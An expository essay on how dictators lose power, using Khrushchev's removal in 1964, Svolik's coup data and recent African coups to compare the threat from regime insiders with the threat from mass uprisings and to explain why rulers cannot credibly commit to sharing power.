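# Insider coups and elite power-sharing as the main threat to dictators

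## What does a dictator need other people for?

Political scientists use the word dictator, or autocrat, for the head of a government that citizens did not choose in free and competitive elections. The word covers kings, generals, party secretaries and presidents who rig their own re-election, however much power they actually have. Members of a dictator's own regime force him out far more often than the crowds that tend to feature in popular accounts. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik attributes more than two-thirds of forced removals between 1946 and 2008 to insiders. Participants' memoirs describe one such case almost hour by hour, the removal of Nikita Khrushchev as leader of the Soviet Union in October 1964.

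### The removal of Khrushchev

By 1964 Khrushchev held the two highest offices in the country, first secretary of the Communist Party and chairman of the Council of Ministers, or prime minister. The Presidium (later renamed the Politburo), a small committee of senior party leaders, took the main decisions. The Central Committee, a lower body of some 170 officials, had the formal right to appoint and dismiss the first secretary. Sergei Khrushchev's *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, a memoir by the leader's son, lists among the plotters the Presidium members Leonid Brezhnev, Nikolai Podgorny and Mikhail Suslov, as well as Alexander Shelepin, a deputy premier, and Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB. Brezhnev and Podgorny ran much of the party machine as secretaries of the Central Committee. Shelepin had led the KGB before Semichastny. The KGB, the secret police, also supplied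 the party leaders' bodyguards, including Khrushchev's.

Khrushchev was warned. In early September a man named Galyukov telephoned for him, reached his son Sergei instead, and described the plot. Sergei told him to report it to Semichastny, but Galyukov replied that he could not, because Semichastny was part of it. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet head of state and an old colleague of Khrushchev's, was assigned the inquiry. Sergei recalls being alarmed that this was done in front of Podgorny, one of the men Galyukov had named. Khrushchev then went on holiday to the Black Sea, and Mikoyan joined him there.

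On 12 October the Presidium met in Moscow without them. Leonid Mlechin, in *The October (1964) Plenum and the Fate of the Country* (2014), a popular history in Russian, describes a nervous meeting about what pretext would bring Khrushchev back without alarming him, and who would speak against him in what order. The members chose agriculture as the pretext. They wanted Petro Shelest, the party chief of Ukraine, to speak early, because Ukraine counted as Khrushchev's base and everyone would understand the signal. They also adopted a written resolution that withdrew one of Khrushchev's memoranda from party offices on the grounds that it was confused, and summoned the Central Committee to Moscow. In Mlechin's reading, once this document existed, no member could back out by telling Khrushchev that they had only been talking. That evening one of them rang the villa (Brezhnev according to Mlechin,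 Suslov according to Sergei Khrushchev), and Khrushchev, annoyed, agreed to fly back the next day.

Members of the Presidium normally came to the airport to greet Khrushchev. On 13 October he found only Semichastny and an aide on the tarmac. That day Semichastny also told military counter-intelligence to report even minor troop movements, especially in the Moscow military district, and replaced Khrushchev's bodyguards. Khrushchev walked into the Presidium at half past three, took the chairman's seat and asked what the matter was. His colleagues attacked him until late in the evening and demanded his resignation, which he resisted. At home he could not get a call through to his wife, who was at a Czechoslovak spa, or to his granddaughter in Kyiv. Mlechin writes that the officers who had sworn to protect him had packed their things and left.

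The next morning he gave in. He told the Presidium, as Sergei Khrushchev later pieced it together, that he would not fight for power against the majority. According to *Khrushchev Voted Out by Reds Secretly*, a press report from that week, most members of the Central Committee had by then gathered secretly in Moscow. In the evening Suslov spent two hours listing Khrushchev's errors to them. Nobody asked to reply, and they voted unanimously to remove him from his offices. Someone proposed expelling him from the Central Committee as well, but the organisers dropped the idea because it required a secret ballot, which they did not trust to be unanimous. Brezhnev became first secretary and Alexei Kosygin became premier.

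The army did not intervene, although the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and other marshals owed their posts to Khrushchev. The CIA's *The Soviet Political Scene*, a memorandum from the end of December 1964, judged that the conspirators had probably sounded out Malinovsky, and guessed that the commanders did "precisely as they were told--nothing". The analysts had little direct evidence about the KGB, so they inferred its role from the outcome. Khrushchev's hold on the security services had seemed as strong as ever until he fell, so a plot against him should have come to light. Because it had not, the CIA concluded that the KGB's leaders must have been in on it. Later Russian accounts support this conclusion. Mlechin gives no references and the son is hardly neutral, but they agree on Semichastny's part, whatever they make of the telephone call.

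Khrushchev's removal in 1964 went smoothly, but Joseph Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, argues from newer archival sources that it could have failed. Khrushchev had countermeasures open to him, timing mattered a good deal, and the plotters themselves thought the move highly risky. They had reason to worry, because Khrushchev had survived being in the minority in the Presidium in June 1957. He got a session of the Central Committee called, and by its third day it was clear that the Central Committee, the army and the security organs would support him, according to the Cold War International History Project's bulletin. He stayed in power, and his opponents fell. A majority in the Presidium was evidently not enough to remove him. The plotters of 1964 had the secret police as well as a majority.

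### The many and the few

Ordinary Soviet citizens had no part in any of this, but the regime could not have lasted long without them. A dictator needs people to guard the border, collect the taxes, keep the files and bring in the harvest. This mass cooperation is the work and obedience of soldiers, police, clerks, workers and taxpayers, and the state collapses if too many people withdraw it.

A dictator also needs people to pass down his orders, because he cannot give them directly to several million soldiers and officials. He gives them to a few dozen people, so he depends on their cooperation as well. These regime insiders are members of his inner circle, the government, the party leadership or the security forces.

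Khrushchev's bodyguards show how the two kinds of dependence are connected. As far as the accounts show, they had no quarrel with him; they kept obeying their chief, who had changed sides. Similarly, elsewhere in the country, the people who had carried out Khrushchev's orders on 12 October were carrying out Brezhnev's a few days later. A ruler can lose office even while the whole population remains obedient, because he relies on other people to pass on his orders.

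Dictators are also overthrown by the people they rule. In December 1989 the Romanian government called a rally in Bucharest so that Nicolae Ceaușescu could condemn riots in the provinces, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries. When that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the streets, but the protests spread and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and after a summary trial soldiers shot him and his wife. Svolik uses the case to illustrate what he calls the problem of control, the conflict between a regime and the population it rules. He complains that most scholars have written as if this were the only serious conflict in a dictatorship, and he adds a second, the problem of power-sharing, which is the conflict between a ruler and his own allies.

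A single dictator may face both the problem of power-sharing and the problem of control. Bashar al-Asad trained as an eye doctor and entered Syrian politics only after his elder brother, the intended heir, died in a car accident. When he became president in July 2000, he could not have governed alone. His father had assembled a group of old comrades-in-arms, businessmen and ruling Baath Party officials who would back Bashar. Svolik calls such a group a ruling coalition, meaning the people who support the ruler and who, together with him, hold enough power to keep the regime in place. Keeping their support, and preventing them from replacing him, was a problem of power-sharing. He faced the problem of control in March 2011, when protests spread across the country. The regime had already raised public salaries and heating-oil subsidies as a precaution. Within weeks it was arresting activists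 and firing live rounds at demonstrators.

In Svolik's account, conflict over power-sharing starts because the ruler wants to gain power at his allies' expense and has the opportunity to do so. That fits Khrushchev's last months fairly well. The CIA analysts collected many grievances against him, from the quarrel with China and the huge grain imports of 1963 to the rising influence of his son-in-law, the newspaper editor Alexei Adzhubei, but could not find one issue that had set off the plot. They thought the clearest issue was personal power. Khrushchev announced policies that the Presidium had not agreed to, and his colleagues had reason to expect changes of personnel at the top. According to Mlechin, his latest plan for agriculture gave party bodies no role in running it. Men who had made their careers as party secretaries saw a threat to their livelihood as well as a bad farm policy.

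Such quarrels also happen in democracies, where ministers sometimes remove their own prime minister, but they seldom need to replace the prime minister's bodyguards first. Svolik traces the difference to two conditions that he considers inherent in dictatorship. One is that no independent authority can enforce agreements among the dictator, his allies and the soldiers and police who work for them. The Soviet party had rules for dismissing its first secretary, and the plotters took care to follow them. But no court would have made Khrushchev respect the vote if he had had the means to ignore it, or protected the plotters if he had won.

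The other condition is that violence is the final arbiter of conflicts. Nobody fired a shot in October 1964, but Semichastny's watch on troop movements makes sense only if he thought troops might move. Mlechin repeats a story that Brezhnev broke down in tears during the plot and said Khrushchev would kill them all. He also repeats Semichastny's claim that Brezhnev had proposed killing Khrushchev, but adds that people who knew Brezhnev doubted it. Neither story is good evidence of what Brezhnev said. But Khrushchev had survived Stalin's court, and the plotters had no guarantee of their own safety if he stayed in power.

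Insiders' ability to remove a ruler matters even when no one is trying to remove him. If he believes that they could do it, he has a reason to consult them and leave their positions alone. This limit on his conduct is called elite constraint. Svolik argues that the threat of removal is the only effective deterrent against a ruler who takes power from his allies, and he uses a formal model to explain why they do not simply make a bargain and keep it. Insiders use the threat to protect themselves, and whether the public also gains is largely a matter of luck. Some of the public did gain after Khrushchev's removal in 1964, when the new leaders soon lifted his restrictions on the private plots that rural families farmed.

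### When the leader goes and the regime stays

Svolik defines a coup as the forced removal of a ruler by regime insiders, whether or not they are soldiers, and gives Khrushchev's fall in 1964 as an example. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz use the word only for an overthrow by members of the regime's own military, which is closer to everyday speech. Khrushchev's fall does not meet their definition, because the army stayed out of it. It is a slightly awkward fit even for Svolik's, which excludes rulers who left by a set procedure, such as a vote of a ruling body, and the Central Committee did vote. "Coup" is still the better word because of everything that surrounded the vote, including the secrecy, the new guards and the dead telephone lines. The historian Isaac Deutscher (1965) called the affair a combination of a palace revolt and a quasi-democratic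 vote, which seems about right.

Khrushchev's removal did not end the Soviet regime. Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the basic rules, formal and informal, for choosing leaders and policies, and they treat it as continuing for as long as the same group governs by those rules. Brezhnev came from the same Presidium as Khrushchev, owed his post to the same Central Committee, and led a party that governed until 1991. One regime can therefore outlive several dictators, as Communist Party rule has in China. A regime can also end through a peaceful succession. In Cameroon, Ahmadou Ahidjo handed the presidency to his prime minister, Paul Biya, who soon narrowed a ruling group drawn from many regions to his own southern ethnic group. Geddes and colleagues count this as a new regime.

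Brezhnev and Podgorny held high office in the Soviet system and had good reason to preserve it, but they wanted a different leader. A dictator whose regime is stable, with quiet streets and an obedient army, may therefore still be in danger from the people who benefit most from that regime.

Artificial intelligence gives the difference between mass and elite cooperation a new importance. If AI systems and the machines they direct could do the work of soldiers, police officers, clerks and factory workers, a ruler who owned them would need far less from the general population. But Khrushchev fell after losing the cooperation of only a handful of men, who ran the party machine and the secret police, while the army's commanders looked on. It is therefore an open question whether a ruler would still need the cooperation of such an elite if machines did the work of everyone else.

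## How do dictators lose power, and has that changed?

Svolik counted 316 dictators who held office for at least a day and lost it by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This excludes natural deaths and set procedures such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could not tell clearly how 13 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of the remaining 303, or 68 per cent, including Khrushchev. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

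Svolik excludes constitutional exits because he wants cases in which the ruler probably did not want to go. A crown prince who succeeds his father is an insider replacing the ruler, but the succession need not involve any conflict. Uprisings and steps towards democracy account for 62 of the forced exits, about a fifth. Svolik argues that if the struggle between regime and population were the main conflict in dictatorships, most of the rulers forced out should have fallen as Ceaușescu did.

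### How Svolik classified the exits

Sorting 303 downfalls into five groups takes much judgement. The groups are defined in the documentation of *svolik_leader*, a version of Svolik's dataset prepared for statistical software. In a coup, a conspiracy led by members of the elite or the military uses or threatens force to depose the leader. In an exit by "consensus", the leader leaves through a collective decision in which he takes part, typically at the end of a term in a communist dictatorship or a military junta.

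Svolik codes Khrushchev's exit as a coup despite the Central Committee's vote, and replacing his bodyguards amounted to a threat of force even if nobody said so. But someone who had only the minutes of that vote could have coded it as consensus. Some insider removals in less well documented regimes may be coded as consensus for the same reason.

The line between a coup and an uprising is just as hard to draw. When military units rebel and large numbers of civilians join them, the exit counts as a revolt. This rule is sensible because otherwise many revolutions would count as coups, but it means that some of the 32 popular uprisings also involved soldiers who had changed sides. The dataset has a separate category for civil war, but the book's five-way breakdown does not.

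Svolik also checked whether the result depends on new leaders, who might face most of the coups because they are inexperienced and often have a weak hold on power. Among rulers who had lasted at least a year, coups still far outnumber every other kind of forced exit. It is harder to dismiss a related concern, that countries that change rulers often weigh heavily in the count because each ruler adds the same amount whether he lasts a few months or forty years. Of the 708 periods in office in the dataset, which covers 135 countries, Haiti supplies 25 and Bolivia 24.

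### A share of what?

The 68 per cent is a share of forced exits only. Many dictators die in office, retire, lose an election or hand over power at the end of a term. Of the 708 periods in office in *svolik_leader*, 643 have a recorded type of exit; nearly all the others belong to rulers who were still in power when the data stop at the end of 2008. Coups account for 202 of the 643 exits, three fewer than in the book, so the insiders' share falls to about 31 per cent when all recorded exits are counted. Sickness and death come next with 86, followed by 59 interim leaders who took office for a stated period and left when it was over.

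| Exits included | Total | Removed by insiders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconstitutional, manner of exit known | 303 | 205 | 68% |
| All nonconstitutional | 316 | 205 | 65% |
| All that broke written or customary rules, including some interim leaders | 390 | 202 | 52% |
| All except the ends of interim terms | 584 | 202 | 35% |
| All | 643 | 202 | 31% |

The top row shows who is usually responsible when a dictator is forced out, while either of the bottom two shows how a dictator's time in office is likely to end. The claim that two-thirds of dictators fall to coups confuses these questions, because the true figure is about a third. Coups are still the most common single way for dictators to lose power by a clear margin, and a dictator in this period was more than twice as likely to leave through illness or death as through a popular uprising.

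Other counts are similar. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, cites work by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein in which coups make up nearly one-third of all exits from office in autocracies and regular transitions just over one-fifth. In Svolik's data, exits that followed the rules make up 39 per cent. Deaths in office may explain much of the gap, since whether to count them as regular transitions is a judgment call. An earlier version of Svolik's count, from 2009, attributed 63 per cent of nonconstitutional removals to insiders.

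*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) summarizes the same data differently. About two-thirds of leadership changes broke the rules, almost half involved the military, and a third were violent. The figures for exits alone are lower, with soldiers openly taking part in 33 per cent and violence occurring in 19 per cent. The higher figures may include changes in which only the new ruler's entry involved soldiers or violence. By either count, most dictators in the data, including Khrushchev, left without bloodshed.

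Svolik built his dataset on an older one, Archigos, which covers the leaders of both democracies and dictatorships and classifies their entries and exits as regular or irregular. Between 1945 and 2015, 158 of the 308 leaders who had come to power irregularly also left irregularly, compared with 213 of the 1,472 who had come to power regularly, or about one in seven. Part of this difference arises because the regular group includes elected politicians as well as dictators. But it does suggest that leaders who take power by force have reason to fear being removed the same way.

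All these datasets cover individual rulers. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) instead covers 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. A regime can end through a coup, a popular uprising, an insurgency or a lost election, or when the elite itself changes the rules, such as by giving everyone the vote in an oligarchy. When Hosni Mubarak succeeded the assassinated Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, and when Brezhnev succeeded Khrushchev, only the leader changed. In Iran in 1979, by contrast, protests drove out the Shah, and another dictatorship, led by clerics with quite different rules and followers, replaced his monarchy.

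Only about 45 per cent of the leadership changes in their data also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than one leadership change in four led to democracy. A researcher who treated every leadership change as the fall of a regime would underestimate the stability of autocracies by about half.

### Fewer coups, and somewhat more revolts

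The ways dictators lost power changed a good deal over the sixty-three years that Svolik's totals cover. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz extended his data to 2012 in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. Coups accounted for almost half of all autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but below 10 per cent in the decade before 2012. Revolts, meaning exits forced by mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots, rose from 4 per cent during the Cold War to 12 per cent after it. Between 2010 and 2012 they accounted for a quarter.

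The last of these figures rests on very few cases. *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, a companion article republished by the Australian broadcaster SBS, lists five countries where mass protest helped to unseat autocrats from 2010 onwards: Kyrgyzstan, Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. If those five make up the quarter, only about twenty dictators lost power in the three years. Four of the five cases belong to a single wave of Arab uprisings. The article also calls revolt the most common way for autocrats to leave office, but a share of 12 per cent does not support that claim, because although revolts had overtaken coups, most autocrats left in other ways.

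Coups' share of exits from power fell by some forty percentage points, while revolts' share rose by eight, so it is also hard to describe the change as revolts replacing coups. Other exits, including elections, term limits, civil war and death in office, made up the rest of the difference, and insiders still bring about some of these. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that insiders remove more rulers than revolts do once the count includes decisions that elites make behind closed doors as well as coups. A politburo that persuades an ageing leader to retire has used much the same power as one that removes him in a coup, but coup statistics do not include his departure.

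Kendall-Taylor and Frantz offer several explanations for the decline. One is that military regimes became rare. They made up 38 per cent of all autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but less than 10 per cent by the time of the essay. Officers who govern as a group remove one another fairly routinely. Coups toppled two of the three leaders of the Argentine military dictatorship of 1966–73, for example. If this is the main cause, the averages fell because the most coup-prone kind of dictatorship nearly died out, and party bosses and civilian strongmen may be in about as much danger from their insiders as they ever were. Settling the matter would require comparing coup rates within each kind of regime, because the overall shares combine them.

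They also point to the end of the Cold War, which changed what Western governments wanted from their clients, and to those governments' later habit of suspending aid after coups. Plotters have less reason to seize power if they expect the government to be short of money. But the aid policy is a slightly odd explanation for why dictators became safer, because it punishes people who overthrow elected governments. The essay's example is Egypt, where the army deposed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. The United States suspended military aid and partly resumed it the following April. Rulers' own precautions against their armies probably also made them safer.

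Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain the rise in revolts mainly by changes in communications. A coup needs only a handful of people, while a revolt needs tens of thousands, each of whom is reluctant to protest alone. Social media make it easier to coordinate, show people how many others are discontented, and spread news of the abuses that set protests off. Because the same tools help the police find the organisers, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz claim only that social media improve the odds of a large protest.

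Democracy has also followed revolts more often than coups. In their data, it followed 45 per cent of exits by revolt and 10 per cent of exits by coup, compared with 20 per cent of all exits. Timing probably explains some of this gap, because revolts became more common after the Cold War, when the collapse of an autocracy of any kind was more likely to lead to democracy than before.

### The record since 2012

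Coups became rare for a time but have since become more common again. The list kept by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, which an online version of Zhu's *Leadership Transitions and Survival* uses, has 245 successful coups between 1950 and 2024. That total includes coups against elected governments, so it can't be used directly to extend Svolik's series. *Leader Survival Data* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) documents a newer dataset that goes back to 1789. But the cases after 2012 are few enough to sort by hand.

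Most of the recent coups took place in Africa. Between August 2020 and November 2025, soldiers there took power, or took more of it, ten times in eight countries. Several of the leaders they overthrew had won reasonably competitive elections, so those coups belong in a separate group from the ones that removed dictators, although press coverage often treats them all as one wave.

| Takeover | Who lost office | His claim to it | Who took over | Was he a dictator? |
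|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta | Won elections in 2013 and 2018 | Army officers | No |
| Mali, May 2021 | Bah Ndaw | Interim president, chosen under the new junta | Assimi Goïta, his vice-president | Yes |
| Guinea, September 2021 | Alpha Condé | Won in 2010; changed the constitution and ran for a third term in 2020 | Mamady Doumbouya, head of the special forces | Borderline |
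| Sudan, October 2021 | Abdalla Hamdok, prime minister | Power-sharing deal between soldiers and civilians | Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, already head of the ruling council | No |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Roch Kaboré | Won elections in 2015 and 2020 | Paul-Henri Damiba, an army officer | No |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | Paul-Henri Damiba | The January coup | Ibrahim Traoré, a captain | Yes |
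| Niger, July 2023 | Mohamed Bazoum | Won the election of 2020–21 | Abdourahamane Tchiani, head of the presidential guard | No |
| Gabon, August 2023 | Ali Bongo | Followed his father in 2009 after a disputed election | Brice Oligui Nguema, head of the Republican Guard | Yes |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Andry Rajoelina | Took power with army help in 2009; won later elections, the last amid an opposition boycott | Michael Randrianirina, a colonel | Borderline |
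| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Umaro Sissoco Embaló | Won in 2019; later dissolved parliament | Army officers | Borderline |

Only three of the ten are clear removals of a dictator by his own insiders. Ndaw's is the weakest case of the three, since he never had much power to lose. In Sudan, the general who already headed the state pushed out his civilian partners, so no dictator fell. In Guinea-Bissau, officers took power the day before the election results were due, and Embaló's opponents alleged that he had arranged the coup to stop the count. Some lists add Chad, where the army installed Idriss Déby's son in breach of the constitution after Déby died in April 2021. But Déby died of wounds from a battle with rebels and was not removed by insiders.

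Coups have therefore become more common again, but many of them were against elected presidents, so the increase is weak evidence that dictators have become less safe from their own side. Gabon is the closest case to Khrushchev's. The Bongo family had ruled since 1967. Within minutes of the announcement that Ali Bongo had won a third term, officers appeared on television to annul the election, and the commander of the unit that guarded the president became the new ruler.

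Insiders removed Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe in November 2017. Mugabe had dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, apparently so that his own wife could succeed him as president. The army put Mugabe under house arrest, the ruling party dropped him as its leader, and he resigned after parliament began to impeach him. Mnangagwa became president. By Svolik's definition this was plainly a coup, although the generals insisted it was not and Mugabe resigned in writing.

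Other long-serving rulers lost power in ways that had little to do with a palace plot. Sheikh Hasina, prime minister of Bangladesh since 2009, had stayed in office through increasingly one-sided elections. She fled to India in August 2024 after weeks of student-led protests in which the security forces killed hundreds of people. Bashar al-Asad survived the uprising of 2011 and a long civil war, but in late 2024 a rebel offensive reached Damascus in under two weeks, and he fled to Russia. In January 2026 American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York, and his vice-president took charge of the government. The following month American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

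These cases are not a representative sample, so percentages calculated from them would be misleading. They include an uprising, a civil war and two foreign attacks, along with one removal by insiders in Zimbabwe and three clear ones elsewhere in Africa. Bangladesh would support a claim made in 2012 that crowds were replacing insiders as the danger to dictators, but Gabon and Zimbabwe would offer it little support.

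### When protest moves the insiders

In November 1987, Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, removed President Habib Bourguiba, who was in his eighties and had led the country since independence. Ben Ali, a former general and interior minister, had a group of doctors certify overnight that Bourguiba was unfit to rule, then took his place under the constitution's provision for incapacity. Svolik counts this as a coup despite the medical certificate.

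In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread from his provincial town to the capital within four weeks. President Ben Ali promised jobs, then lower food prices, and finally that he would not run for re-election. On 14 January 2011 he fled to Saudi Arabia. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz class his fall as a revolt, and without the crowds he would have stayed in power.

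The crowds never reached Ben Ali, who still had an army, a large police force and a presidential guard when he left. What those forces did in his last days decided the outcome. The army did not fight to save him, and his own prime minister announced on the evening he left that he was taking over. It is less clear whether the army's commander, Rachid Ammar, refused an order to fire on demonstrators, as a well-known story claims, because later accounts have cast doubt on whether anyone gave such an order. According to Geddes and colleagues, soldiers and civilians who had supported Ben Ali's rule then cooperated in moving the country towards democracy. Ben Ali lost the support of insiders in 2011, as Bourguiba had in 1987, but this time popular protests came first.

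Syria had protests in the same months, but its inner circle held together and al-Asad stayed in office for another thirteen years. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz trace the difference to the security forces. They report that some scholars think the Tunisian and Egyptian armies resisted calls for a bloody crackdown because they were relatively professional, whereas Syria's security services were largely clan-based and rushed to defend the regime. The comparison covers only a few countries, which differ in many other ways, but it fits the case of Ceaușescu, who fell when his army stopped using force.

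Insiders have a reason to wait for mass protests before moving against a dictator. A general who wants the ruler gone usually cannot safely find out how many of his colleagues agree. Large protests show all of them at once that the ruler is in trouble and that defending him may mean killing people and perhaps standing trial for it later. Protests also give them an excuse to remove him. Algeria's army chief, Ahmed Gaïd Salah, had long backed the ailing president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika. In 2019, after weeks of marches against a fifth term for Bouteflika, Gaïd Salah called for him to be declared unfit for office, and the president resigned within days. Nine days later, Omar al-Bashir of Sudan fell in much the same way. Crowds had camped outside army headquarters in Khartoum, and his defence minister announced his arrest on television.

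Madagascar in 2025 is another such case. Young people began demonstrating over water and power cuts in September. In October an army unit called CAPSAT joined them, and its colonel soon became president. The same unit had helped bring the ousted president, Rajoelina, to power in 2009.

A dataset that allows one type of exit per ruler has to classify each of these falls as either a coup or a revolt. Bashir's looks like a coup and Ben Ali's like a revolt, largely because Sudanese officers announced that they were removing the president, while Tunisian officers let theirs leave by himself. This classification hides that in both cases the crowds and the officers probably needed each other to remove the ruler. The threat from insiders is therefore hard to separate sharply from the threat from the masses. Insiders also matter more than the number of coups suggests, because in several of the best-known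 revolutions they denied the ruler the crackdown he wanted.

### Is the most common exit the main threat?

A rough annual rate of removal is a better guide to danger than a share of exits, so even if insiders account for most forced removals, they are not necessarily what a dictator should fear most. Geddes and her co-authors have data on 4,587 country-years, each a year in the life of one country. Dividing that total by Svolik's 205 coups gives about one removal by insiders for every 22 years of dictatorship. His 32 uprisings give one removal for every 143 years, or one for every 74 if the 30 rulers who stepped down under public pressure are included. These figures are approximate because the two datasets cover slightly different countries and years, but an error of a few per cent would not close the gap.

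The larger difficulty with counting exits is that rulers act on the dangers they foresee. After the protests of 2011, the largest in Russia since the 1990s, Vladimir Putin brought in a new treason act and a law that made many organisations with foreign funding register as foreign agents, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount in the article republished by SBS. He evidently saw crowds as a threat, but because he did not fall to a revolt, the episode adds nothing to the count. Dictators who rotate their ministers and split up their armies likewise prevent some coups.

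Smith (2023) tests what makes governments more or less accountable, using selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by the number of supporters they need to stay in office. Leaders change institutions according to how likely they think a coup or a mass uprising is. They react to visible warning signs, and if they react well, the coup or uprising never happens. The estimated risk of a coup or revolt therefore predicts institutional change better than actual coups and revolts do.

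Rulers' precautions affect the count of forced exits, but it is not obvious which way they bias it. A revolt needs thousands of people in the street, so it is hard to hide while it grows, and a ruler with enough police can often break it up early. The small number of successful uprisings may therefore owe a lot to repression. A plot among six insiders is much harder to detect, and even a warning may not stop it. Khrushchev was given the names of plotters but still flew back to Moscow, where he was removed. Coups may make up so many of the forced exits partly because precautions stop them least reliably. In that case, a dictator can learn from past exits which threats are likely to get past the usual defences, but much less about what would happen if those defences changed.

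Failed attempts add a little evidence, since they show dangers that the ruler survived. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) separates successful coups, failed attempts, thwarted plots that officials reported, and plots that officials merely alleged. It warns that authorities often use such allegations to justify repression. A ruler who wants to arrest his rivals has good reason to claim he has found a conspiracy, so rulers themselves create some of the evidence on failed coups and plots.

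Failed coups also change a dictator's later odds of losing power. Timoneda and co-authors studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that rulers often concentrate power in their own hands soon after surviving an attempt. The ruler learns from the plot who is disloyal and gains a pretext to act. A failed coup can thus leave the remaining insiders weaker than before, although lists of how dictators left office don't include it.

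Dictators presumably also care about what happens to them after they fall. Khrushchev lost his office and went home, but Ceaușescu was executed. Geddes and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a dictator who falls with his regime is more likely to be punished than one whose regime survives, unless the successor is a democracy. A coup by colleagues often leaves the regime in place, while an uprising puts the whole ruling group at risk. A ruler might therefore reasonably spend more on riot police than the share of dictators ousted by uprisings would justify, because he is insuring against the worse outcome. His insiders have good reason to approve the spending, since they would fall with him.

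Years without a coup are also hard to interpret. A dictator can govern for decades without one whether his allies are strong enough to constrain him or have become too weak to try. Insiders are a serious threat in the first case and hardly a threat in the second, yet both cases appear in the data as long tenures without coups.

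## Why can a ruler and his allies not simply agree to share power?

A coup is a dangerous way to settle a dispute. The ruler may lose his life as well as his office, and plotters who fail can expect prison or worse. Both sides would usually do better with a bargain in which the ruler consults his allies and leaves them in control of their ministries, budgets and military commands, while they let him stay in office. Rulers and their allies often make such bargains, but they find it much harder to convince each other that the bargains will last.

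### Promises without an enforcer

Suppose a general wants to seize the presidency and needs help from the commander of the capital's garrison, the chief of police and the head of the state oil company. He promises each of them a lasting share of power and money, and all three take a serious risk to help him. Once he is president, they have already taken that risk, and he could keep the money he promised them or spend it on people he owes nothing. No court will enforce his promise. The three can foresee this before the coup, so they have reason to doubt him when he most needs them to believe him.

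A promise to share power would benefit both sides, but it is not credible because nobody can enforce it later. Economists call this a commitment problem. A ruler may fully intend to share power, but he cannot prove in advance that he will still want to when he no longer has to. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2013) argues that power-sharing succeeds only when the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Their earlier working paper with the same main title explains that the two sides do not appoint a referee because anyone strong enough to overrule the ruler would limit the power that he and his allies want to keep for themselves.

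A wronged ally can therefore punish the ruler only by helping to replace him, and cannot adjust that punishment to fit the offense. A minister whose budget the president has cut by a tenth must either accept the loss or join a plot that could get him killed, so the president can take a good deal from him before the plot looks like the better choice.

Gehlbach and colleagues find the same difficulty in many of a dictator's other dealings. He may promise the army money and privileges for putting down a revolt, then withdraw them once the revolt is over. He may encourage businessmen to invest and later confiscate what they have built. In each case, the ruler decides whether to do his part after the other side has done its part.

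A reputation for rewarding supporters helps a ruler win their trust, but he can still cheat them one at a time. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, takes the idea of reputation from the Greek writer Xenophon, who held that Cyrus the Great established himself by becoming known for rewarding his captains after a victory. Myerson compares a leader in a crisis to a banker, because his supporters work now for credit that they will collect later. If the ruler cheats one supporter, the others have reason to react only if they hear about it and expect one another to react too, so Myerson emphasizes courts and councils where supporters meet.

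The ruler's inability to bind himself also hurts him. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that if a dictator cannot commit to sparing allies who support the regime instead of plotting against it, loyalty is no safer for them than conspiracy. He is then in permanent danger from rivals inside and outside the regime. He would gladly give up some of his freedom to mistreat his allies in exchange for their trust, if he could.

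A ruler can give his allies enough power to defend their share themselves. An ally who commands an army division does not have to rely on the ruler's good faith. But he may also decide to take the rest, and he cannot credibly promise not to, just as the ruler cannot credibly promise to keep paying him. Paine, a political scientist, calls this the threat-enhancing effect of sharing power. He points to medieval France, where the Capetian kings were for centuries weaker than their most powerful duchies, such as Burgundy.

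Sometimes the allies already have that power before the bargaining starts. Paine's *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* (2020) gives the example of Nigeria just after independence. In many former colonies, members of ethnic minorities with better access to schooling dominated the officer corps but not the civilian government. Nigeria's government saw members of such a group as rivals but tolerated a shaky arrangement with them, because trying to exclude them would probably have set off a coup or a rebellion.

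The allies cannot make binding promises to one another either, which occasionally protects the ruler. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors (2008) in which any group may eliminate the others if it has more power than they do, and the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. If three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker ones could together eliminate the strongest. But the weakest will refuse, because the person with 4 would then eliminate him, so all three stay.

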